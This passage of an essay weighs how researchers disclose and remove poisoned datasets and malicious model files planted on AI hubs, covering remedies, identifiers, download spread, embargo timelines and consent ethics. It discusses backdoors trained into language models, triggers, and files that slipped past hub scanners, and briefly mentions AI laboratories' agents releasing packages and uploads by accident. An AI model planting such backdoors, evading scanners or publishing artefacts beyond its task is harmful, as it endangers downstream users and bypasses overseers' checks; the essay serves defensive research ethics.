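Once a model has learned a behaviour from poisoned data, the behaviour no longer depends on contact with the person who planted the data, so that person cannot stop it by switching off a server. Only the model's owner can act then, which makes it more important for the owner to find out.

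Another difficulty, which Lent and colleagues discuss, is that an open model may no longer have a maintainer. They recommend doing what is possible, such as posting a warning on the model's page or writing to the people behind the original paper. A planted artefact does not have this problem while its author still controls the account.

### What counts as a fix

Project Zero has often struggled to agree with vendors on whether a flaw is fixed. This is getting harder because some vendors now protect users without a patch, for instance by temporarily switching off part of a program. The team will still track fixes, but its publication date no longer depends on them.

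A useful notice about poisoned data would list the status of each known remedy instead of marking the matter closed, since a single status would be misleading. Suppose a hub deletes a dataset on the day of the report, one company retrains its model a month later, and another never does. The second company's product would still be unfixed, even though the dataset is gone from the hub.

Lent and colleagues illustrate the problem with LAION-5B, a very large collection of links to captioned images. Its makers took it offline after researchers found that it included child sexual abuse material. Companies that had already trained models on it then had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk that the models would produce illegal images. Nobody had planted the material as a test, but these companies were in the same position as someone who has trained on a poisoned dataset. Disclosure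 could alert them to the decision they faced, but it could not repair their models.

Retraining without the poisoned examples is the most reliable remedy and often the most expensive. Further training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place. An owner can also restrict how a product uses the model's answers, for example by having a person check any code the model writes, or withdraw the model.

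Hostile code in a model file can be simpler to remove than poisoned weights. If someone derives a new model from that file, saving the new model's weights in a format that cannot hold code leaves the hostile code out. The same conversion does not remove poisoning, because the unwanted behaviour is in the weights themselves.

### Copies that outlast the original

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the spread of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as risky in its public database. Public code on GitHub mentioned 3,757 of them, in 5,040 repositories. People had used 136 flagged models as the starting point for 419 further models. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

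One flagged model, which classifies the mood of a text, had 24 derivatives. Only four had moved to the code-free Safetensors format, so the other 20 may have kept the file type that caused the warning. Five software projects had packed the model into container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs. Deleting the model from Hugging Face would not remove it from those images.

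These figures measure the spread of models rather than the spread of attacks. A flag does not prove malice, and the model that appeared most often in public code was one that Hugging Face had made for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues also studied models that Protect AI had flagged, rather than models that a hub had removed. If a hub removed a model, some projects would stop working, which would at least alert their developers.

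The study's main lesson for disclosure is that a warning on the original model's page does not appear in the other places where people use the model. Willis made a similar point about chips and phones, but a phone maker usually knows whose chip it bought. A person using an application in a Space may not know which model it uses, let alone which dataset that model was trained on.

### Which identifier applies

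Defenders need a name for the problem they are looking for. The standard name for a software flaw is its CVE number, which vendors, customers and scanning tools can all use to identify it. CERT/CC seeks a CVE number for every eligible flaw it handles and prefers vendors to assign the numbers for their own products.

A fault in a hub's loading software fits this system easily, but a deliberately poisoned dataset does not, because the dataset is itself the harmful item rather than a product with a flaw in it. Assigning a number to the hub scanner's failure to detect the dataset would not help a company find out whether it had a copy.

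Scanning model files for a flaw that has a CVE number can also flag harmless files. In Ali and Case's comparison, the scanner ModelAudit flagged 91 of 252 harmless models, partly because ordinary weights matched its pattern for a known CVE. Protect AI's codes have a similar limit, since they describe a type of threat that many models may share.

The most useful identifiers for a planted artefact are the full repository name, the version and the hash of each file. Removing a single row changes a file's hash, so a researcher who has planted poisoned text should also publish a hash for each poisoned row. A company could then search a merged collection for those rows without the researcher publishing their text. Reformatting the text would prevent an exact match, so a search that found nothing would not prove that the collection was clean.

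An owner who finds a match still needs to know whether the model learned the backdoor, and testing for that usually requires the trigger. Publishing the trigger would help every owner, but also anyone who wanted to attack their models. Lent and colleagues generally favour releasing test code where appropriate, because attackers will recreate it anyway and defenders have less time. The researcher should probably send the trigger for a working backdoor privately to owners who ask for it, but can publish the trigger for a harmless behaviour on the first day, which is another advantage of an inert design.

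### Telling people who already have a copy

A software maker can often show a warning inside the product or send an update. A hub that allows downloads without an account may be unable to identify the people it should warn. Hugging Face reportedly told the six-month dataset's author that it could not notify past downloaders. A gated repository avoids some of this problem because its owner has a list of the accounts that received access.

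Package registries do not generally write to each downloader either, but they keep better public records. An outsider was able to establish from PyPI's log when the registry had quarantined the package published by Anthropic's model. The npm registry typically replaces a malicious package with an empty placeholder that carries a security notice. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, keeps a public database that gives each reported malicious package its own number. A company can automatically check its installed packages against such a database, including packages that the registry has since deleted.

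The public record of a removed model may depend on whoever found it. HiddenLayer found Open-OSS/privacy-filter in May 2026. The repository imitated an OpenAI release and installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access to it. HiddenLayer provided the detailed advice, naming the files that people might have run and listing other repositories connected with the attack. Disabling a page prevents new downloads, but somebody also has to tell people who already ran the files to change their passwords.

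Nguyen and colleagues inadvertently showed another way to reach users when they found thousands of projects by searching GitHub for exact model names, which programmers usually write into their code. After removing a harmful dataset, a hub could run the same kind of search and post a warning in each project that mentions the dataset. The list would probably be short for a single dataset. The search would miss private code and renamed copies, so the hub would still need to post a public notice.

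### How quickly exposure can grow

A few days' delay might do little harm with the reported six-month dataset, which had only 120 downloads in its first month, but other uploads have spread much faster. The table uses download counts for three malicious repositories from Ali and Case and from Expert Insights' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repository Racked Up 244,000 Downloads* (2026).

| Repository | Downloads | Time online | Average per hour |
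|---|---|---|---|
| Model that contacted a server on AWS | 108 | 3 days | 1.5 |
| Imitation of MiniLM, a small language model | 126 | Up to 1 hour | At least 126 |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | About 244,000 | Under 18 hours | More than 13,500 |

All three figures probably overstate the number of people involved, because scanners such as ModelShield also download new models, and someone had probably inflated the privacy filter's count. Even if only 1% of the filter's downloads were genuine, it reached about as many users in 18 hours as the dataset reportedly reached in six months.

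A researcher cannot know beforehand how quickly people will download an artefact. At the slowest rate in the table, it would gain about 70 downloads in two days, 1,600 in CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period and 3,200 in 90 days. At the MiniLM copy's rate, it would pass 3,200 in just over a day.

HiddenLayer warned about the privacy filter without delay. The first version of its article, dated the day of the discovery, described the repository as still among the most popular on the site. An embargo would have made no sense, because the attackers already knew about the malware and silence could only have hidden it from the victims. People who download a researcher's artefact need a warning just as soon, even if the payload turns out to be harmless.

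### Two clocks for one experiment

A researcher who has planted an artefact and found a gap in a platform's checks needs two deadlines. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hub's scanner can read a certain file format. The hub scans only public files, so on 1 March 2027 the researcher publicly uploads a dataset with an inert payload. An hour later, the scanner labels it safe.

| Date | Removing the dataset | Publishing the scanner's weakness |
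|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 9:00 | The researcher uploads it | |
| 1 March, 10:00 | The researcher deletes the files and leaves a warning on the page | The researcher sends the hub a private report with a copy of the dataset |
| 3 March | The researcher looks for copies and asks their hosts to remove them | The hub confirms that its scanner cannot read the format |
| 8 March | The researcher updates the warning with the final download count | The researcher announces that a report exists, without technical details |
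| 15 April | | The researcher publishes the weakness, fixed or not |

The deadline for removal is one hour because the scanner has returned its result by then. The researcher can delete the files without the hub's agreement and does not need the two days that Hugging Face spent on Ali and Case's report. The deletion has to include earlier versions, since a site that keeps a repository's history may continue to serve the old files.

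The researcher waits CERT/CC's 45 days before publishing. Project Zero's schedule would extend the wait to 30 April, and Lent and colleagues' upper limit would extend it to 30 May. The hub may need that time, because adding support for a new format to a scanner takes work. If it finishes early, the hub and the researcher can agree to publish sooner. If attackers start exploiting the gap, the researcher should shorten the wait, perhaps to the seven days that Google and Anthropic allow for flaws under attack. If the repair means changing a format that many programs share, CERT/CC's allowance for changes to standards would justify a longer wait.

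The announcement on 8 March follows the approach of a trial that Willis described in July 2025. Project Zero publicly named the vendor, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting each flaw, but withheld the technical details. Willis hoped that downstream companies would watch for the fix. Here the announcement would also make it harder for the hub to ignore the report.

The two deadlines conflict somewhat, because a public warning about the dataset reveals that something harmful got past the scanner, and an attacker might work out how from the type of file. The researcher can reduce this risk by leaving the details of the scanner's failure out of the warning. If nobody downloaded the dataset during its hour online, there is nobody to warn, and the page can stay offline without explanation until 15 April.

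One of Ali and Case's findings supports keeping the scanner's weakness confidential for a while. The model that contacted AWS was packaged in a way that other researchers had shown could get past hubs' scanners, and Ali and Case believe this was the method's first recorded use in a real attack. The uploader may have discovered the method independently, but an attacker could still use a known gap on a live hub, so hubs need a chance to close such gaps before researchers publish them. A long embargo is harder to defend, since anyone with a free account can upload a file and see what label it gets.

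The person who created the dataset left it up for six months before removal and gave Hugging Face only a few weeks to improve its checks, when the removal period should have been the shorter of the two. If an AI laboratory's agent releases something by accident, the time allowed for removal starts when somebody notices.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Some researchers want a reporting system designed for AI instead of one borrowed from software security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that many problems with a model are not security vulnerabilities. They propose fuller documentation of a model's intended use, so that anyone can report behaviour that departs from it. An independent panel would settle disputes between the person reporting a flaw and the model's owner, and automatic checks would help verify reports.

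This would suit poisoned data in one respect. If a dataset's page describes it as filtered for quality but it teaches models to write dangerous code, it plainly departs from its documentation, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. But a panel would be too slow for the first response. A hub should be able to disable a suspicious dataset within hours and discuss any objections later.

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) make three proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*: standard reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes at AI companies that legally protect people who follow those rules, and shared arrangements for passing a report to everyone it affects. The third addresses the largest gap in the treatment of poisoned data, since one dataset may affect many models whose owners don't know of each other. A standard report would need a few extra entries,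 such as the hashes of the poisoned rows and the dates when the data was online. The legal protection is less relevant because it is meant for people who test a company's system, and it would be hard to extend to someone who exposes that company's users to a new danger.

This kind of reporting has had at least one substantial trial. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, hundreds of people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel judged their reports and paid for those that showed a need to correct the model's documentation. That was a scheduled event with a willing owner and staff on hand, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary hub would cope with reports about strangers' uploads.

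OpenAI's and Anthropic's new disclosure deadlines cover flaws that the companies report to others. Anthropic's timetable does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Neither company's policy sets a date by which it must tell customers that a model was trained on poisoned data.

The most practical objection to any of these schemes is the volume of disclosures. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can run an experiment on hundreds of models automatically, but coordinated disclosure depends on people writing to one another. ITPro reports that 100,000 software vulnerabilities had already been discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Anthropic's policy excludes AI-discovered flaws that no person has reviewed, and a hub would need a similar filter.

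Ali and Case tested conventional scanners on a sample of 10,000 models. The scanners produced 565 alerts between them, of which eight were real. If every alert had gone straight to Hugging Face as a report, its staff would have read about 70 false reports for each real one. A researcher who reports an artefact they planted themselves doesn't add to the false alarms, because they know which file is harmful and why.

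## Whether a harmful artefact may be left up: the arguments compared

In each of the four experiments in the table below, researchers put something deceptive on a live service without asking the people it would reach. The table omits the AI laboratories' agents because nobody at the laboratories chose to publish what the agents uploaded, so nobody had to decide whether to leave it up.

| | Linux patches, 2020 | PoisonGPT, 2023 | Hugging Face dataset, 2025–26 (unverified) | ClawdHub skill, 2026 |
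|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None from reviewers | None reported | None | Users clicked "Allow" on a misleading request |
| Deception | False names, faulty fixes | Misspelled publisher name | False claim of quality filtering | Faked download count, lookalike web address |
| Payload | Small bugs that could expose a weakness | One false fact | Working backdoor | One request to a server and a message |
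| Duration | 9 to 21 August | Unknown | Six months | About eight hours |
| Exposure | Reviewers' time; no planted flaw merged | Over 40 downloads | 2,400 downloads | 16 executions |
| Notice to platform | Full details after eight months | None before upload | After six months | Unclear whether before upload |
| Notice to users | Not needed, as no flaw reached them | Partial warning on the page, then an article | An article after seven months, without the account's name | Immediate message to those who ran it |
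| What it showed | Reviewers caught three flawed patches | The edit barely changed a hate-speech score | No complaint led to removal | The counter was easy to fake, and some users ran a hidden command |

Only the dataset had to stay online for a long time to produce its experiment's result. Of the three experiments on AI platforms, that one also had the most dangerous payload and the longest delay before users were warned.

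### The case for giving no warning

People who expect a faulty upload look harder for it. If a hub told its moderators that a poisoned dataset would appear in June, it would learn only how they work when warned. Attackers give no notice, so an announced test measures a level of care that users don't normally get. This argument is strong for tests of moderators and users but weak for tests of automatic scanners.

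A better argument for live tests is that separate tests cannot show how well several defences work together. Suppose a scanner misses 20% of harmful files in a private test, and users overlook 30% in a study with volunteers. If the mistakes are unrelated, 6% of harmful files will get past both. But the figure could be anywhere from zero, if users catch every file the scanner misses, to 20%, if they overlook all of them.

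Researchers could narrow that range by showing volunteers only the files the scanner missed. They still wouldn't learn whether a busy user would file a report or whether a moderator would read it. A file on the live platform tests all of those steps at once.

Not testing can also do harm. Lent and colleagues argue that security researchers should consider the damage that abandoning a study might cause. If a hub's operators wrongly believe that users will report poisoned data, real attackers will benefit until that belief is corrected.

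### Risks that strangers did not accept

The main objection to leaving a planted artefact up is that people who download it bear a risk they never agreed to. The researcher chooses the risk and receives credit for the finding, while the downloader may have to clean up a computer or retrain a model.

The best-known ethical guide for this kind of work is *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts the 1979 Belmont Report, a standard guide to medical and behavioural research, to computing. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good), justice, and respect for law and the public interest.

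Dittrich and colleagues want ethics boards to compare a study's risks with those people already face online, such as crashing programs and infected machines. This comparison gives some support to defenders of live tests. Anyone who downloads from an open hub already runs the risk that a stranger's file is harmful, so an inert payload may add very little.

However, their example is a researcher who runs malware on his own machine, behind several layers of protection, and might infect someone else by accident. A planted artefact is meant to reach strangers. The comparison with everyday risk also does not justify leaving up a working backdoor, which adds to the danger the researcher wants to expose.

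Under the principle of beneficence, researchers weigh the risk to individuals against the benefit to society. Their own gains, such as Mithril's waiting list and the publicity for AIR's skill marketplace, don't count. The benefit to society includes only what the live test adds to a private one, which was close to nothing for PoisonGPT.

Justice concerns who carries the burden. Dittrich and colleagues say researchers should not arbitrarily target people based on characteristics such as technical competency. AIR advertised its skill to marketers, salespeople and designers. AIR could answer that these people do install skills, so the choice wasn't arbitrary. But they are less likely than programmers to be able to check what a script did to their computers.

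The principle of law and public interest requires researchers to be open about their methods and accountable for what they do. An anonymous author falls short of this because a harmed user has nobody to complain to. False names and descriptions may also create legal problems beyond unauthorised access. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) identifies penetration testing, invented online identities and attacks on AI as methods that anti-fraud laws may affect.

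### Models that nobody can recall

Poisoned data raises a further objection, because models trained on it remain after the data is removed. The researcher therefore cannot promise people who have already used the data that the test will ever end for them.

Leaving a harmful artefact up conflicts with a basic part of consent. Dittrich and colleagues hold that research subjects must be free to withdraw without suffering for it. A company that discovers a backdoor in its model can withdraw only by retraining or abandoning the model, and it may never discover the backdoor.

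They also advise researchers to prepare for harm before a study begins, for example by listing the people they would have to notify. When researchers cannot reach everyone affected, they can notify a service provider with the authority and means to reduce the harm. The dataset's author reportedly learned only at the end that Hugging Face could not contact past downloaders. A researcher who had known this beforehand would have had a good reason not to upload a working backdoor.

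Poisoned data that trains a model to do something trivial, such as print a message, avoids most of this problem, though the company might still have to remove the nuisance behaviour.

### Telling one trusted insider

Surprise does not require complete secrecy. A researcher could tell a hub's head of security about a planted artefact, as in a penetration test, while the hub's moderators and users carried on as usual.

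The insider would make the test safer. If a user reported the file, the insider could confirm within minutes that it was a test and say exactly what it did. The insider could also stop the test if downloads passed an agreed limit or if someone appeared to be using the file in a product. The evidence might also improve, because the insider could use the platform's records to distinguish repeated downloads by one account from downloads by many.

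The insider, however, has an interest in the result. A head of security might quietly alert the moderators, adjust the scanner or remove the file early to make the platform look vigilant. Researchers could reduce this risk by telling the insider only that a test would take place within three months, and giving the file's name and hash to an outside coordinator, who would release them if a user complained or the test reached its limit. The insider could still urge everyone to be careful for those three months, so the safeguard would be imperfect.

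An insider may also face a conflict of duties. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, imagine a conference reviewer who finds that a confidential paper reveals a serious flaw in their employer's product. Telling the employer could protect its customers, but it would break the reviewer's promise of confidentiality. An insider who saw a hospital download a planted file would have a similar problem. The agreement should settle it in advance by letting the insider end the test at any time, whatever the effect on the result.

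Some platforms have nobody suitable to approve a test. ClawdHub was largely one developer's project, so the person with the authority to approve one might also have been the person whose vigilance it measured. An outside coordinator could hold the details of the test but could not take the skill down.

Defenders of unannounced tests also argue that platforms ignore private warnings. They sometimes do, which is a good reason to set a date for publishing a weakness in a platform's checks. But it does not justify leaving the artefact online, since removal and publication can have separate deadlines.

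A platform might also refuse the test or never reply. Dittrich and colleagues accept that useful research may become impossible if every organisation involved has to agree, but they still consider it undesirable to do risky research without the organisations' involvement, "or at least awareness". A researcher who tells a hub about a planned test and hears nothing is therefore in a better position than one who never wrote. That might be enough if the payload is inert, but an unanswered notice does not protect people who download a working backdoor.

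Even if an insider fully agreed, the users would not have consented. *The Menlo Report* says that a platform's operators may be able to consent for customers whom a researcher cannot practicably reach. Whether they can depends on the platform's relationship with its users, including the terms of service they accepted, and this kind of consent is meant for studies of minimal risk. The Linux kernel community would not accept it, because its rule requires each developer involved to agree.

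### When research may deceive people

Under the US rules in force when Dittrich and colleagues wrote, a study had a human subject if the researcher obtained a living person's identifiable private information, or obtained data about them by intervening in their life or interacting with them. Intervening included changing a person's surroundings for research, and Dittrich and colleagues suggest that those surroundings could include the person's computer.

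O'Reilly's test probably meets that definition, because his skill ran a command on people's machines and recorded the result. The dataset's author collected only download totals, so that experiment might fall outside the definition even though its payload was much more dangerous. Dittrich and colleagues recommend starting instead with whether a study could harm people, whether or not they are its subjects. They warned in 2012 that boards with little computing expertise might wrongly exempt risky studies. Kohno and colleagues think that the University of Minnesota's researchers and ethics board both missed the human side of the Linux experiment.

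An ethics board can waive consent, including for a study whose participants don't know they are taking part. The table applies the four conditions that *The Menlo Report* lists to an inert payload and a harmful one. Neither O'Reilly nor the dataset's author is known to have needed a board's approval, but Dittrich and colleagues wrote for independent and corporate researchers as well as those at universities.

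| Condition for waiving consent | O'Reilly's skill | The reported dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The risk to subjects is minimal | Arguably met, since the payload made one request and displayed a message | Not met, since the backdoor worked as an attacker's would |
| The waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare | Doubtful, because the command ran under false pretences | Not met |
| The study would be impracticable without a waiver | Met for studying how users respond, but not for testing the download counter | Met for studying users' vigilance, but not for testing scanners |
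| Subjects receive further information afterwards, where appropriate | Met for those who ran the skill | Poorly met, because the warning was late and incomplete |

A researcher who proves that a warning would spoil the result meets the third condition but still has to meet the other three. The dataset fails the first, and a longer or better measurement would not change that.

Debriefing means explaining a deception to the people who were deceived. Dittrich and colleagues note that boards may require it to repair lost trust, and that subjects may be allowed to have their data destroyed. O'Reilly's on-screen message was a good start, but a fuller debriefing would also have listed what the server had recorded and offered a way to have it deleted.

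A researcher who sends people fake phishing emails might argue against telling them afterwards, because learning about the deception would harm them more than the email did. *The Menlo Report* leaves it to the board to weigh this argument against the value of the study. Similarly, someone who hears that a planted file ran on their computer may spend a day replacing passwords, even if the payload only displayed a word.

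Kohno and colleagues consider a starker case, in which researchers find a flaw in a medical implant that nobody can repair because the manufacturer has gone out of business. They assume that nobody will ever exploit the flaw. Telling patients respects their right to know, but some may have a useful device removed out of needless fear.

The planted file is an easier case, because no researcher can be as certain as that example assumes, and users can check their computers far more easily than patients can have surgery. False reports about O'Reilly's skill also appeared later, so people who had run it were better off hearing the truth from its author.

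### Where weighing outcomes and respecting consent disagree

Kohno and colleagues use such dilemmas to compare two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and in the version used here they choose the action with the most benefit after subtracting the harm. Deontologists judge an action by duties and rights, such as the right to decide what happens to one's own property. Kohno and colleagues favour neither tradition, and aim to help people who disagree find out whether they dispute the facts or the moral standard.

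For a consequentialist, a live test with a planted artefact is worthwhile if *V* is greater than *nh* and no less harmful live test would do as well. Here *V* is the value of what the live test reveals beyond what a private test could have revealed, *n* is the number of people exposed, and *h* is the average harm to each.

With an inert payload, *h* can be small. If each of the 16 people who ran O'Reilly's skill spent two hours checking their computer, that was 32 hours of work in total. A discovery that protected a marketplace's many users could easily justify that. O'Reilly's result is harder to defend, because *V* was small for a fault he could have shown without involving real users. But a better-designed test of how users respond to permission requests might be justified.

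A deontologist would still object, even if the experiment affected few people and caused no loss, because running a command on one stranger's computer under false pretences violates that person's right to choose. Shortening the experiment or improving its design would not answer this objection. Someone who places less weight on the momentary use of a computer may find it too strict.

Weighing outcomes and requiring consent usually lead to the same conclusion, that a harmful payload should not be left up. Suppose that one in 1,000 downloads of the reported dataset led to a product with a security hole. The 2,400 downloads would then have produced two or three such products, each with an unknown number of users. The only benefit of the later months was a tighter estimate of how rarely people report poisoned data. Someone who weighs outcomes would conclude that this benefit did not justify the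 harm, and someone who insists on consent would have rejected the experiment before the first download.

In principle, a consequentialist might accept a harmful payload, such as a live backdoor, if it were the only way to prevent a much larger attack, while a deontologist might still reject it. None of the experiments in the table comes close to meeting that condition. A researcher who could show such an urgent danger could probably also persuade the platform to cooperate.

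The conditions for waiving consent offer a workable compromise between the two. They allow researchers to go without prior consent for the sake of knowledge, but only when the risk is minimal and people's rights and welfare do not suffer. Under these conditions, a researcher might leave an inert artefact up for hours or a few days to answer a question that no private test could answer. An insider would monitor it, and anyone who ran it would immediately receive a message. Researchers should not post a working backdoor, and anyone who already has should remove it at once.

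Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against choosing an ethical framework to support a decision they have already made. A researcher who cites good results when consent is missing, and the downloader's free choice when the results are bad, can defend almost anything. They add that sometimes the right decision is not to do the research.

### What the major conferences require

Academic security conferences now review the ethics of submitted papers. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces this partly to the Linux experiment and to an earlier study of internet censorship that may have put unsuspecting users at risk. It treats USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, ACM CCS and NDSS as the four leading conferences. The table gives their current or most recent rules.

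| Conference | Ethics statement | A rule that affects planted artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | Authors must consider safer methods, even if these are harder to carry out |
| USENIX Security 2027 (preliminary call) | Strongly encouraged | The committee may still reject a paper on ethical grounds |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required when authors register a paper | Harm includes wasting staff time and upsetting or confusing users |
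| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | The conference follows USENIX's 2026 policy |
| NDSS Symposium 2027 | Optional | An ethics board's exemption may not be enough |

None of these conferences bans live experiments without consent. USENIX, which has the most detailed guidelines, expects authors to analyse the possible harm to the service and its other users, reduce even small risks and explain why the experiment was necessary. It does not accept an earlier, similar experiment as sufficient justification. Authors should also normally debrief people they have deceived, even mildly.

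The reported dataset would almost certainly fail USENIX's ethics standards. USENIX expects researchers to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, unless they can show convincingly that a delay serves users or the public. The dataset's author waited for the sake of the experiment, to see how long the file would go unnoticed. USENIX also explicitly calls it unethical to do something despite foreseeing that it may cause harm and then write about how others could avoid that harm, so ending the article with safety recommendations would not make the study acceptable.

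O'Reilly's test would have a better chance, but reviewers would probably still object to it. Its immediate message fits what USENIX expects of debriefing, and the test stopped within hours. But reviewers would ask why he needed to involve strangers to demonstrate a fault in a counter. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the Linux paper in 2020, they would also have to consider the confusion of users who suddenly read that someone had hacked them. The symposium now has a research ethics committee that can recommend rejection.

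A test with an inert payload, a trusted insider and a fixed limit on downloads could plausibly pass at any of the four, depending on the reviewers. USENIX counts a violation of rights as a harm even when nobody suffers a tangible loss, but it also allows authors to weigh harms against benefits. If the two approaches conflict, authors have to explain why they followed one of them, and careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same explanation.

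Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 members of the research community, and found that ethics requirements differ between conferences and change from year to year. When USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing, so the figure is weak evidence of how many authors had done unethical research. Some interviewees feared that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write the section instead of thinking about the problem themselves.

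Conference review also comes too late to protect people from the experiment itself, because by the time a committee reads about a poisoned dataset, people have already downloaded it. Hantke and colleagues discuss proposals for researchers to register studies in advance and for institutions to share review boards that could examine a study before it begins. Either measure would have given the Minnesota group a chance to hear the kernel developers' objections before sending a patch.

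Mithril, O'Reilly and the dataset's author did not need a conference to accept their work, since they could publicise it through blogs, social media and the press. People like them would face prior review only if platforms required it for permission to test, or if a company's managers insisted on it.
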